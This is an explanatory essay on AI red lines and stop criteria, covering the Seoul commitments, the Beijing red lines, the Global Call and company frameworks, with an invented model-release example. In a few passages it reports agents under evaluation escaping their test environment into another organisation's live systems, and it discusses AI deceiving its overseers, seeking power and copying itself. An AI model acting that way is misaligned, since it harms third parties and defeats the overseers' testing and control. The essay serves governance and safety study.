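# Red lines and stop criteria for AI deployment, and the limits of AI governance frameworks

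## What an AI governance framework is and where it can say stop

An AI governance framework is a written set of rules by which a company, a government or a standards body manages the risks of AI systems. Much of it is procedure, such as who tests a system, who approves it and what its developer must publish. Some frameworks also contain a stop criterion, which is a stated condition under which people should stop developing, releasing or using a system, temporarily or permanently. A red line is a stricter limit, declared in advance, that nobody may cross whatever the expected benefit.

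Most of these rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and files are easy to copy, so whether a developer can still stop a model from being used depends largely on who has a copy.

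Why write stopping conditions down in advance? Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that older high-risk industries worked out their safety practices by learning from accidents. AI developers may not get the same chance, they argue, because some harms could be global or irreversible, and because a dangerous ability could appear before anyone has a safeguard against it. The price is that developers have to write rules for abilities nobody has yet seen, on thin evidence. The industry's own account, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), describes risk estimates for frontier AI as mostly qualitative, where a nuclear engineer would have numbers. (The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.)

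### Whom each kind of framework binds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's own published policy for severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it. *Published company policies*, an index kept by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy up to version 3.4, five of them from 2026. Revisions can be justified, since both the tests and the threats change. But Stelling and colleagues observe that outsiders can't easily tell an improvement from a weakening unless the company explains its edits.

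A statute binds every company that fits its definitions. Two that apply directly to frontier models, the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, rely on the companies' own documents, so a promise that began as voluntary can become legally binding. California, for instance, requires a large developer to publish a framework and can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

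Voluntary standards and codes bind whoever adopts them, and some carry more weight than the word "voluntary" suggests. No company has to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, but signing is a way to show compliance with the AI Act, and more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in 2025, offers non-binding guidance.

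International commitments are public promises that governments make to each other, or that companies make to governments. The ones on frontier AI are political and carry no penalty, though a company that breaks one risks embarrassment and perhaps stricter regulation later.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments prompted most company frameworks. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, that sixteen companies had agreed to them. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, which include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 nations and the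 EU made a parallel promise by signing a ministerial statement at the same summit.

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies commit to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also agree to explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. As a stop criterion, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds.

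That promise is strong, but the text around it leaves a lot open. The companies choose their own thresholds. The commitments contain no number and no list of forbidden abilities. They state that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they appoint no one to assess this. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said in the same statement that regulation would have to accompany it.

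Four more companies joined later, making twenty signatories. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published frameworks by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's undated list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the other eight. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing similar.

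### From threat to decision

The published frameworks differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same procedure, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a company called Calder is training a language model called Tern, which will be more capable than any of its earlier models.

Calder begins with threat modelling, which means working out how someone could use the model to cause serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes how analysts can start from a catastrophe and work back to how AI might help cause it, or start from the model's abilities and work forward to how they could be misused. Good practice combines the two. Calder's analysts settle on one path, in which a person with an undergraduate science degree and bad intentions uses Tern to produce a known pathogen.

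Next Calder has to find out what Tern can do at its best. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will look harmless in a test, but a user may later find a wording that gets around the refusals. So testers use a version that refuses little or nothing, connect it to tools such as web search, and sometimes train it further on the task in question. In Calder's test, sixty volunteers with basic biology training each plan a laboratory procedure that stands in for the dangerous one. Five of the thirty who have only a search engine produce a workable plan, compared with fourteen of the thirty who have Tern.

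Before the test, Calder wrote that it would treat any doubling of the success rate as dangerous. Fourteen is nearly three times five, so Tern has crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards usually come first. Specialists call this kind of rule an "if-then commitment" because the company must take a specified action if the model shows a specified ability.

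A capability threshold is easy to confuse with a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm. Risk depends on the model's capabilities, who can use it, and how well its protections hold, so a highly capable model with good protections may carry less risk than a weaker one that anyone can use without restriction.

Calder now adds safeguards, which are measures that make Tern's abilities less likely to lead to harm. A filter scans questions and answers and blocks dangerous biology. Customers who need that kind of biology for legitimate research must prove who they are. Calder also tightens security around the weights, because a thief who copied them could run Tern without the filter.

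Someone then has to judge the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after these steps. Calder hires outside specialists to attack the filter, and they extract a dangerous answer in 6 of 200 attempts, above the ceiling of 2 that Calder had set. Stelling and colleagues recommend this kind of pairing, in which a measurable sign of danger triggers a measurable standard for the safeguards. They say a developer who can't meet the standard should commit to a pause. Tern would not move forward under that rule, because its safeguards missed the standard.

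Some at Calder object that a rival's public model already gives much the same answers. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other available systems already pose. It has some force, because holding Tern back protects nobody if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. But when every developer compares its model with the last release, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids the problem, but it puts a careful developer at a disadvantage when competitors use weaker safeguards.

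In the last step, Calder's chief executive accepts or rejects the safety team's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Chief executives often make the final decision at real companies too. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides after advice from an internal safety group, and may accept residual risk. Calder's chief executive delays the launch. Engineers rebuild the filter, the specialists get through once in another 200 attempts, and Tern goes on sale.

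Tern's numbers are simpler than real ones, and even they support weaker conclusions than they appear to. One success in 200 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate above 2 per cent, which is more than Calder meant to allow. Turning a filter's failure rate into a probability that people die also requires a model of attackers, laboratories and chance. The EU AI Act, California's law and the Seoul commitments all call for risk assessment, but Jackson and colleagues find that they largely leave the method undefined.

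### Four places to stop

A developer can stop a model at four points: during training, before internal deployment, before public release and after release. Calder stopped Tern once, just before public release. The evidence about a model generally gets better at each later point, but stopping gets more expensive.

A company can halt training without any customer's agreement, because the weights are still on its own machines and nobody depends on them. It loses time and the computing power it has already paid for. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve published frameworks. METR's reason for stopping this early is that merely possessing a dangerous model is a hazard if thieves could take the weights. But a half-trained model shows only part of what it will later be able to do. When Calder's testers checked Tern midway, its biology scores were rising but still below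 the threshold, so halting then would have meant giving up an expensive project based on a forecast.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public has access. By this point the company has paid for the training, and its engineers have a finished tool that could speed up their work, including work on the next model. Stopping would mean leaving it unused while rivals use theirs. There is also less outside pressure to stop, since customers and journalists may not know that the model exists. Some rules do cover internal deployment, such as California's law, which requires developers to describe how they review risks before using a model extensively in-house.

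The evidence is usually at its best so far just before public release, because testers can attack the finished model and its finished safeguards. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment. But the expected revenue, the launch date and the possibility that a competitor may launch first all discourage a stop at this point. Short of a full halt, the company can release the model in stages, starting with small groups of users, or keep the weights and give customers access only through its own servers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the form of release by multiplying a model's expected harm by a factor, which is 1 for open access through the developer's servers, below 1 for restricted access, and potentially above 1 when anyone can download the weights. The researchers assumed these factors rather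 than measuring them, but the ordering is hard to dispute.

After release, stopping means withdrawing a system that people already rely on. Customers have built products on the model, and some of the harm may already have happened. Suppose that a month after launch, someone publishes a prompt that bypasses Tern's filter. Calder still runs the only copies, so it can fix the filter for every user at once, switch off answers about biology, or, if it is willing to cut off paying customers, take Tern offline.

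None of that would work if Calder had released Tern as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer's last chance to stop such a model is before releasing it, because afterward the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters many casual users, but a motivated person can still find the file elsewhere or keep a copy they already saved.

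## What makes something a red line

Calder's fictional model, Tern, reached a level of ability the company had called dangerous, and Calder still sold it once the filter worked. This was within the rules because Calder had set thresholds but no red lines. A red line does not let a company carry on once it has fixed the problem. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on AI behaviours and uses. If Calder had drawn one against selling any model with Tern's biology skills, the better filter and expected sales would not have justified selling Tern.

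Other kinds of limit give developers more options. A developer whose model reaches a capability threshold can usually add safeguards and continue, and one that exceeds a risk threshold can get back under it by protecting the model better or restricting who uses it. An early-warning trigger is a test result set short of a threshold to give people time to test more closely and prepare. Tern's rising biology scores halfway through training could have served as one.

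People use "red line" more loosely than this. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) told the 25 researchers that a red line is a limit that should trigger "a big response" when crossed. That definition would also cover many capability thresholds.

Loose use of the term "red line" does the most damage when it blurs absolute bans with conditional halts. A rule that no AI system may ever launch a nuclear weapon is an absolute ban. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a conditional halt, which requires the company to stop further development above a critical level of cyberattack ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement, cite that rule as a red line already in operation, although OpenAI could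 resume work under it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar for superintelligent systems in general, with safeguards required before each successive threshold. Conditional halts are easier to accept because nobody gives anything up permanently. But someone has to judge whether the condition has been met, and that is often the company that wants to continue.

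A red line also needs a consequence. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, argue that an impact assessment has an effect only if it can end in a decision not to go ahead. They point out that American regulators have long made such decisions about ordinary products, and banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths. Chinese and Western scientists proposed a more drastic consequence for AI in a statement reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They wanted any system that crossed a red line to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, which nobody could do for an open-weight model.

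### Uses, behaviour and capabilities

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group of advisers that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, separates unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. A use line restricts what people may do with AI. For example, a city that tracks its residents with AI cameras breaks a use line against mass surveillance. Social scoring, in which a government rates citizens by their conduct, is another common example of an unacceptable use, and all 193 member states of UNESCO have adopted a recommendation against it. A behaviour line restricts what an AI system may do, even when a user asks for it. An AI assistant that taps into the neighbours' webcams to find its owner's lost dog breaks a behaviour line, even if the request was innocent.

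A capability line covers what a model could do, whether or not it has done it. With self-replication, for example, a system crosses a behaviour line when it copies itself without permission, and a capability line as soon as it is able to. Many proposals mix the two, including the Global Call's list of examples, which describes behaviours as things AI systems "can do".

The kind of red line affects how it can be enforced. Authorities usually punish forbidden uses afterwards, as they do most human misconduct. For lines on AI behaviour, the Forum's advisers would add design requirements before release where the harm is severe enough. A capability line depends almost entirely on testing, since the aim is to find the ability before anyone uses it.

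Governments' red lines mostly prohibit particular uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that where these jurisdictions prohibit anything about general-purpose AI, they mostly prohibit ways of using it, and the EU's list of banned practices is similar. The international debate is mostly about red lines on capabilities, which would require developers to show before release that a model lacks a dangerous one. Governments probably favor bans on uses because these resemble laws that courts already apply, while a ban on a capability needs officials who can test for it.

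The Forum's advisers also suggest three criteria for a good red line. The prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be obviously unacceptable, and the prohibition should apply everywhere. They list nine candidates, from self-replication to discrimination, and concede that several do not meet all three criteria. Countries disagree about defamation and about which groups the law should protect from discrimination. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is on almost everyone's list of red lines. It is obviously unacceptable but hard to define, because how much the advice helps depends on what the user already knows and intends.

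### The Beijing statement

The best-known set of red lines came from scientists at a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between researchers from China and the West. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the statement's signatories.

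The red line on replication and improvement rules out any system that could copy or upgrade itself, or create a new system of similar or greater ability, without "explicit human approval and assistance". This is a limit on capability, and the words "and assistance" make it stricter than it looks. A system that needed no human help would seem to cross the line even if engineers always gave permission first.

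The line on power seeking concerns behaviour. No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence, and everything turns on "unduly".

Under the red line on weapons, no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Because this line concerns a system's effect on people, a tester has to compare what people accomplish with and without the system, as Calder did with its sixty volunteers.

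The red line on cyberattacks again concerns capability, requiring that no system be able to autonomously carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

The red line on deception protects the other four. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of them. If one could, its results on every other test would be unreliable, and the testers might not know.

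The scientists also described how governments could enforce the red lines. They would register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or ability. Access to world markets would depend on national rules that had passed an international audit. Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. Developers and government funders would also spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which is the only number in the text. The scientists gave no figure for serious losses and no measure of "substantially". They left the task of turning the lines into tests to later work, to be done before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them.

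*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically when the scientists presented the lines to them. No government adopted the lines at the time. At a later meeting, the scientists asked in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that developers prove to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines like those from Beijing.

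### The Global Call and its deadline

Campaigners launched the Global Call on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to have the lines operational and robustly enforced by then. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Signatories who work for companies that the lines would bind include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer.

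The Call's text specifies no red lines. The organisers offer examples separately, such as bans on delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI and on developing systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them. But they endorse none of these, and leave the wording to scientists and diplomats. This surely made it easier to gather signatures, but a signature therefore shows support for having red lines and very little about where the signatory would draw them.

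The organisers report that the same six areas came up at all their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They see this as a sign of convergence, though people who attend a campaign's workshops are likely to be sympathetic already.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* gives a more detailed record of one of those meetings, the Athens Roundtable, which was held in London in December 2025. The 76 invited experts, from 16 countries, discussed bans on models that update their own weights as they run, on hidden communication between models and on criminal sentences decided by AI. Although The Future Society co-manages the Global Call, the experts it brought together were doubtful about a treaty and did not expect governments to accept binding international limits soon. They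 broadly agreed that the practical route in the near term was to write red lines into public purchasing, sector regulation and model laws that each country could adapt.

The organisers had hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and refine them at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. They hoped that a General Assembly resolution or a group of willing states would then open treaty negotiations by December. With under four weeks left in the year, governments have no such agreement.

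Much of the diplomacy favoured lighter regulation instead. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that all the G20 members, including China and Russia, backed an American framework in early September. The framework favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reports that AI executives signed a "morally binding" promise to police themselves at the end of that month.

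On 21 September, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched the joint statement that came closest to what the campaigners wanted, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 22 leaders who endorsed it asked for mandatory testing before release, and for UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. But the statement is not binding and does not define any thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the endorsers, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The call is much weaker without the United States and China, where most frontier models are built.

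The proposed line on autonomous weapons, a use line with much longer diplomatic preparation, also missed a 2026 deadline. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start this year. On 21 November, states agreed to keep talking until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Three days later, Guterres made the appeal reported in Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), which in effect moves the target to late 2027.

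On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham hopes the G20 will agree the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*), but he told MPs that the world could not wait that long to act (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

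For now, the compact is a red line in name only. It forbids an outcome, loss of control, but does not specify which acts or abilities would cross the line or who would then have to stop. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, which could supply some of this detail. American support looks doubtful. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

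### The argument for fixed lines

The case for drawing fixed lines, despite all this, rests on four premises, and someone can accept one and reject another.

Supporters of red lines argue that some harms cannot be undone. Fines and lawsuits work when a company can pay for the damage and do better next time, but they are no use after a pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI. Supporters therefore want to ban the acts that could cause such harms.

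Critics answer that bans also sacrifice benefits, and that people draw them when they know least about what they would lose. One frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues that developers might give up progress for nothing if they reach a feared milestone, such as automated AI research, and find it's "not that big of a deal". Another pointed out that a line drawn too late is useless. Supporters can reply that they want only a short list, covering harms so bad that no plausible benefit would outweigh them. That is convincing for some uses, such as nuclear launch decisions, where the world loses almost nothing by keeping AI out. It is less convincing for capabilities, because a model that can find security flaws for attackers can also find them for the people trying to fix them, and a ban would take the ability away from both groups.

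The next premise is that it's better to settle red lines before a dangerous model is finished, because by then its developer has paid for it and a rival may be about to launch. One former frontier-company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The Global Call's organisers cite Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War as an example of how a line declared in advance can hold under pressure. Early in 2026, the company refused to drop the contract's limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

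A company may treat everything short of a published red line as permitted, and train its next model to score just below the forbidden level. A related problem, according to an interviewee of Field and colleagues, is that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger people were worried about.

The usual remedy is to draw the line well short of the harm and make developers prove that their systems won't cross it, as nuclear operators must show that failure is very unlikely before they start a reactor. I think the serious disagreement is about this remedy.

 

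Developers of today's language models probably cannot prove such a thing, according to the post on the OECD's site. A strict burden of proof would therefore keep current frontier models off the market until someone found a more provable way to build them. The post accepts that consequence, but most developers and many governments would not.

Supporters also argue that prohibitions are the easiest rules for rivals to agree on. Governments that disagree about most other things still share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. Rivals have reached at least one such agreement. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* recounts.

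But vague wording makes agreement look easier than it is. People who all oppose power-seeking AI may disagree about whether an agent that requests more computing time has sought power. The OECD post suggests defining clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. For power seeking, it suggests a ban on actions that leave a system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. That is better than "unduly", but it still needs a cut-off, because installing a useful piece of software also makes an agent more capable. The cut-off can be arbitrary, as speed limits are, and still be possible to obey.

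The last premise is that states have prohibited risks outright before, instead of trying to manage them. Jackson and colleagues cite the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as examples. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. States agreed the landmine treaty without the largest military powers.

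These precedents are less encouraging on verification. Inspectors can weigh a stock of nerve agent, but an AI model is a file, and its abilities have no physical quantity to measure. One frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues that it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules, and others feared that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The landmine treaty is an imperfect precedent for a different reason. Its members could give up their own mines, but a coalition without the United States and China can't give up American and Chinese models. It could only keep them out of its markets, as the Beijing scientists proposed.

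The best reply is to inspect how companies build and release models. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that this process can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Athens participants suggested usage logs from companies that rent out computing power, tamper-proof records of training runs, and licensed private inspectors. Such measures could plausibly catch a large unregistered training run, but an inspector would learn less from them about what the finished model can do. The Athens participants also doubted that anyone could verify whether a human "in control" of a weapon was doing more than rubber-stamping the machine's choices.

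The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about red lines, but almost all favoured transparency, such as mandatory reporting on automated research. They were not a random sample, since 25 of the 182 people the team invited agreed to take part. Reporting rules are easier than red lines to adapt as the technology changes, but they don't by themselves require anyone to stop.

### The Beijing lines on hard examples

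Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations, is a good test of the line on cyberattacks. According to the campaign group PauseAI, the AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. It is unclear whether a model like that crosses the line if the public can't use it.

On the plainest reading, restricting access makes no difference, because the line concerns what a system is "able to" do, and the scientists wanted enforcement to cover systems that companies have developed as well as those they have deployed. Anthropic could fairly object that a simulation doesn't prove the model could cause serious losses on a real, defended network, though better tests might settle that. It could also argue that the "system" includes the model's filters and access rules, and that with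 these in place it can't attack anyone on a stranger's orders. But that reading turns a ban on an ability into a judgement about safeguards, which a capability threshold already requires, and a thief who copied the weights would get the model without the safeguards. So Mythos is at the line or over it. The Global Call's example, however, would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of cyberoffensive agents, so it would allow a restricted release.

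If an agent breaks into a test replica of a bank's network and moves imaginary money, it has not crossed the World Economic Forum group's behaviour line against breaking into computer systems, because that line concerns unauthorised access and the testers gave permission. Under the Beijing wording, success in a realistic enough test would show that the system had crossed the line before the test began. With any capability line, if developers learn that they have crossed it only after building the system, they can obey it only by stopping earlier, at a warning trigger.

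Real tests are harder to judge. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) recounts how agents under evaluation at OpenAI got out of their test environment and reached another organisation's live systems. That crosses the behaviour line even though it began as a test, because the other organisation had not agreed to take part. Whether it crosses the Beijing line depends on whether the agents could have caused serious losses. Getting into live systems without human direction is strong evidence that they could, but it isn't conclusive. A UN-mandated panel called the episode an early warning of one way humans could lose control, which is a milder verdict than saying that a red line had been crossed.

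The line on self-improvement is the hardest to apply, because companies already use models to help build their successors. As long as researchers approve and assist with each step, nobody has shown that a model has crossed the line. But the line prohibits the ability to self-improve without researchers, and the Athens participants thought any cut-off would be contentious because improvement is continuous and has already begun. Anthropic's new rule, announced on 30 November, is a conditional halt. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable.

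Whether an AI system can copy itself depends largely on whether engineers have kept its weights out of its reach, although the OECD post treats copying as one of the easier things to define. Copying a file takes almost no skill, so any agent that can run commands on the machine where its weights are stored could probably do it.

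## Capability thresholds in company frameworks

The Beijing scientists' red line against self-copying has largely dropped out of the biggest developers' own stopping rules. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication that would have triggered stronger safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company reduced this threshold to a checkpoint for further testing, having decided that replication at the level it originally considered did not call for more protection. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, is about self-copying. OpenAI lists replication among the abilities it is still researching. The threats that METR found most often in company policies were cyberattacks, automated AI research and help with biological weapons.

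### Why companies test for ability

Companies base their thresholds on capabilities mainly because they can test these before anyone is harmed. To base a threshold on risk, a company would have to estimate how many people want to make a pathogen, how many of them have a laboratory, and how often they would fail anyway. Testers can't observe any of that in advance, but they can compare how beginners perform with and without the model, as Calder did.

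An ability threshold also lets a company clear most models with little analysis. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each threshold as the smallest set of abilities the model would need. If a model lacks those abilities, Google accepts it without estimating anything about attackers, because the model couldn't contribute much to the harm whoever used it. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to consider attackers and safeguards too.

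OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for a capability only if testers can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

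The demand for measurement leaves some dangers without a threshold. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons off its main list in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. (It also pointed to physical obstacles, such as getting hold of fissile material.)

A test can also miss some of a model's abilities. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better tools or prompts. Google uses early-warning triggers, called alert thresholds, because a model could cross a main threshold between two assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but Google may instead move the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the main threshold.

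### High and Critical at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the danger from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route "with no ready precedent".

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and the assistance is measured against what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class. It also reaches Critical if, when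 connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human involvement.

In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, with tools and without human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

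For AI self-improvement, High means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it if an agent outperformed human research scientists, or if the company made a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such an improvement took about twenty weeks in 2024.

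Because the comparisons are with 2021 and 2024, a model can't slip back under a threshold just because rivals have caught up. (The safeguards that OpenAI requires can still move with the competition.)

Reaching OpenAI's High capability threshold mostly delays a model's release. OpenAI must tighten security while it develops the model, and if the model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it gives outsiders access. For cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using the model internally on a large scale. For self-improvement, High requires only tighter security.

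In all three areas, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, regardless of release plans. But version 2 contains no Critical standard, and its appendix on safeguards gives examples only for High. If a model crossed the Critical threshold, OpenAI would have to write the standard when the model already existed.

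OpenAI anticipated this problem, writing in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But it announced the update only on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, eleven days after deciding that its Astra model might already have critical cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still applied the two conditions from version 2 of the framework, which are set out in *Path to Astra* (2026).

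The halt rule may also be in the wrong document to be legally enforceable. OpenAI offers a separate text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under California's law and the EU code of practice. When OpenAI (2026) announced that text in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. California's ability to fine OpenAI for ignoring its own halt rule may therefore depend on how much of the rule the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats. Anthropic also handles California's requirements in separate documents.

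### From a test score to a decision at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model. Its testers, like Calder's, use a version that almost never refuses, and they begin with automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical.

Staff put the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive, which might involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. The group uses "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so no score automatically determines the decision.

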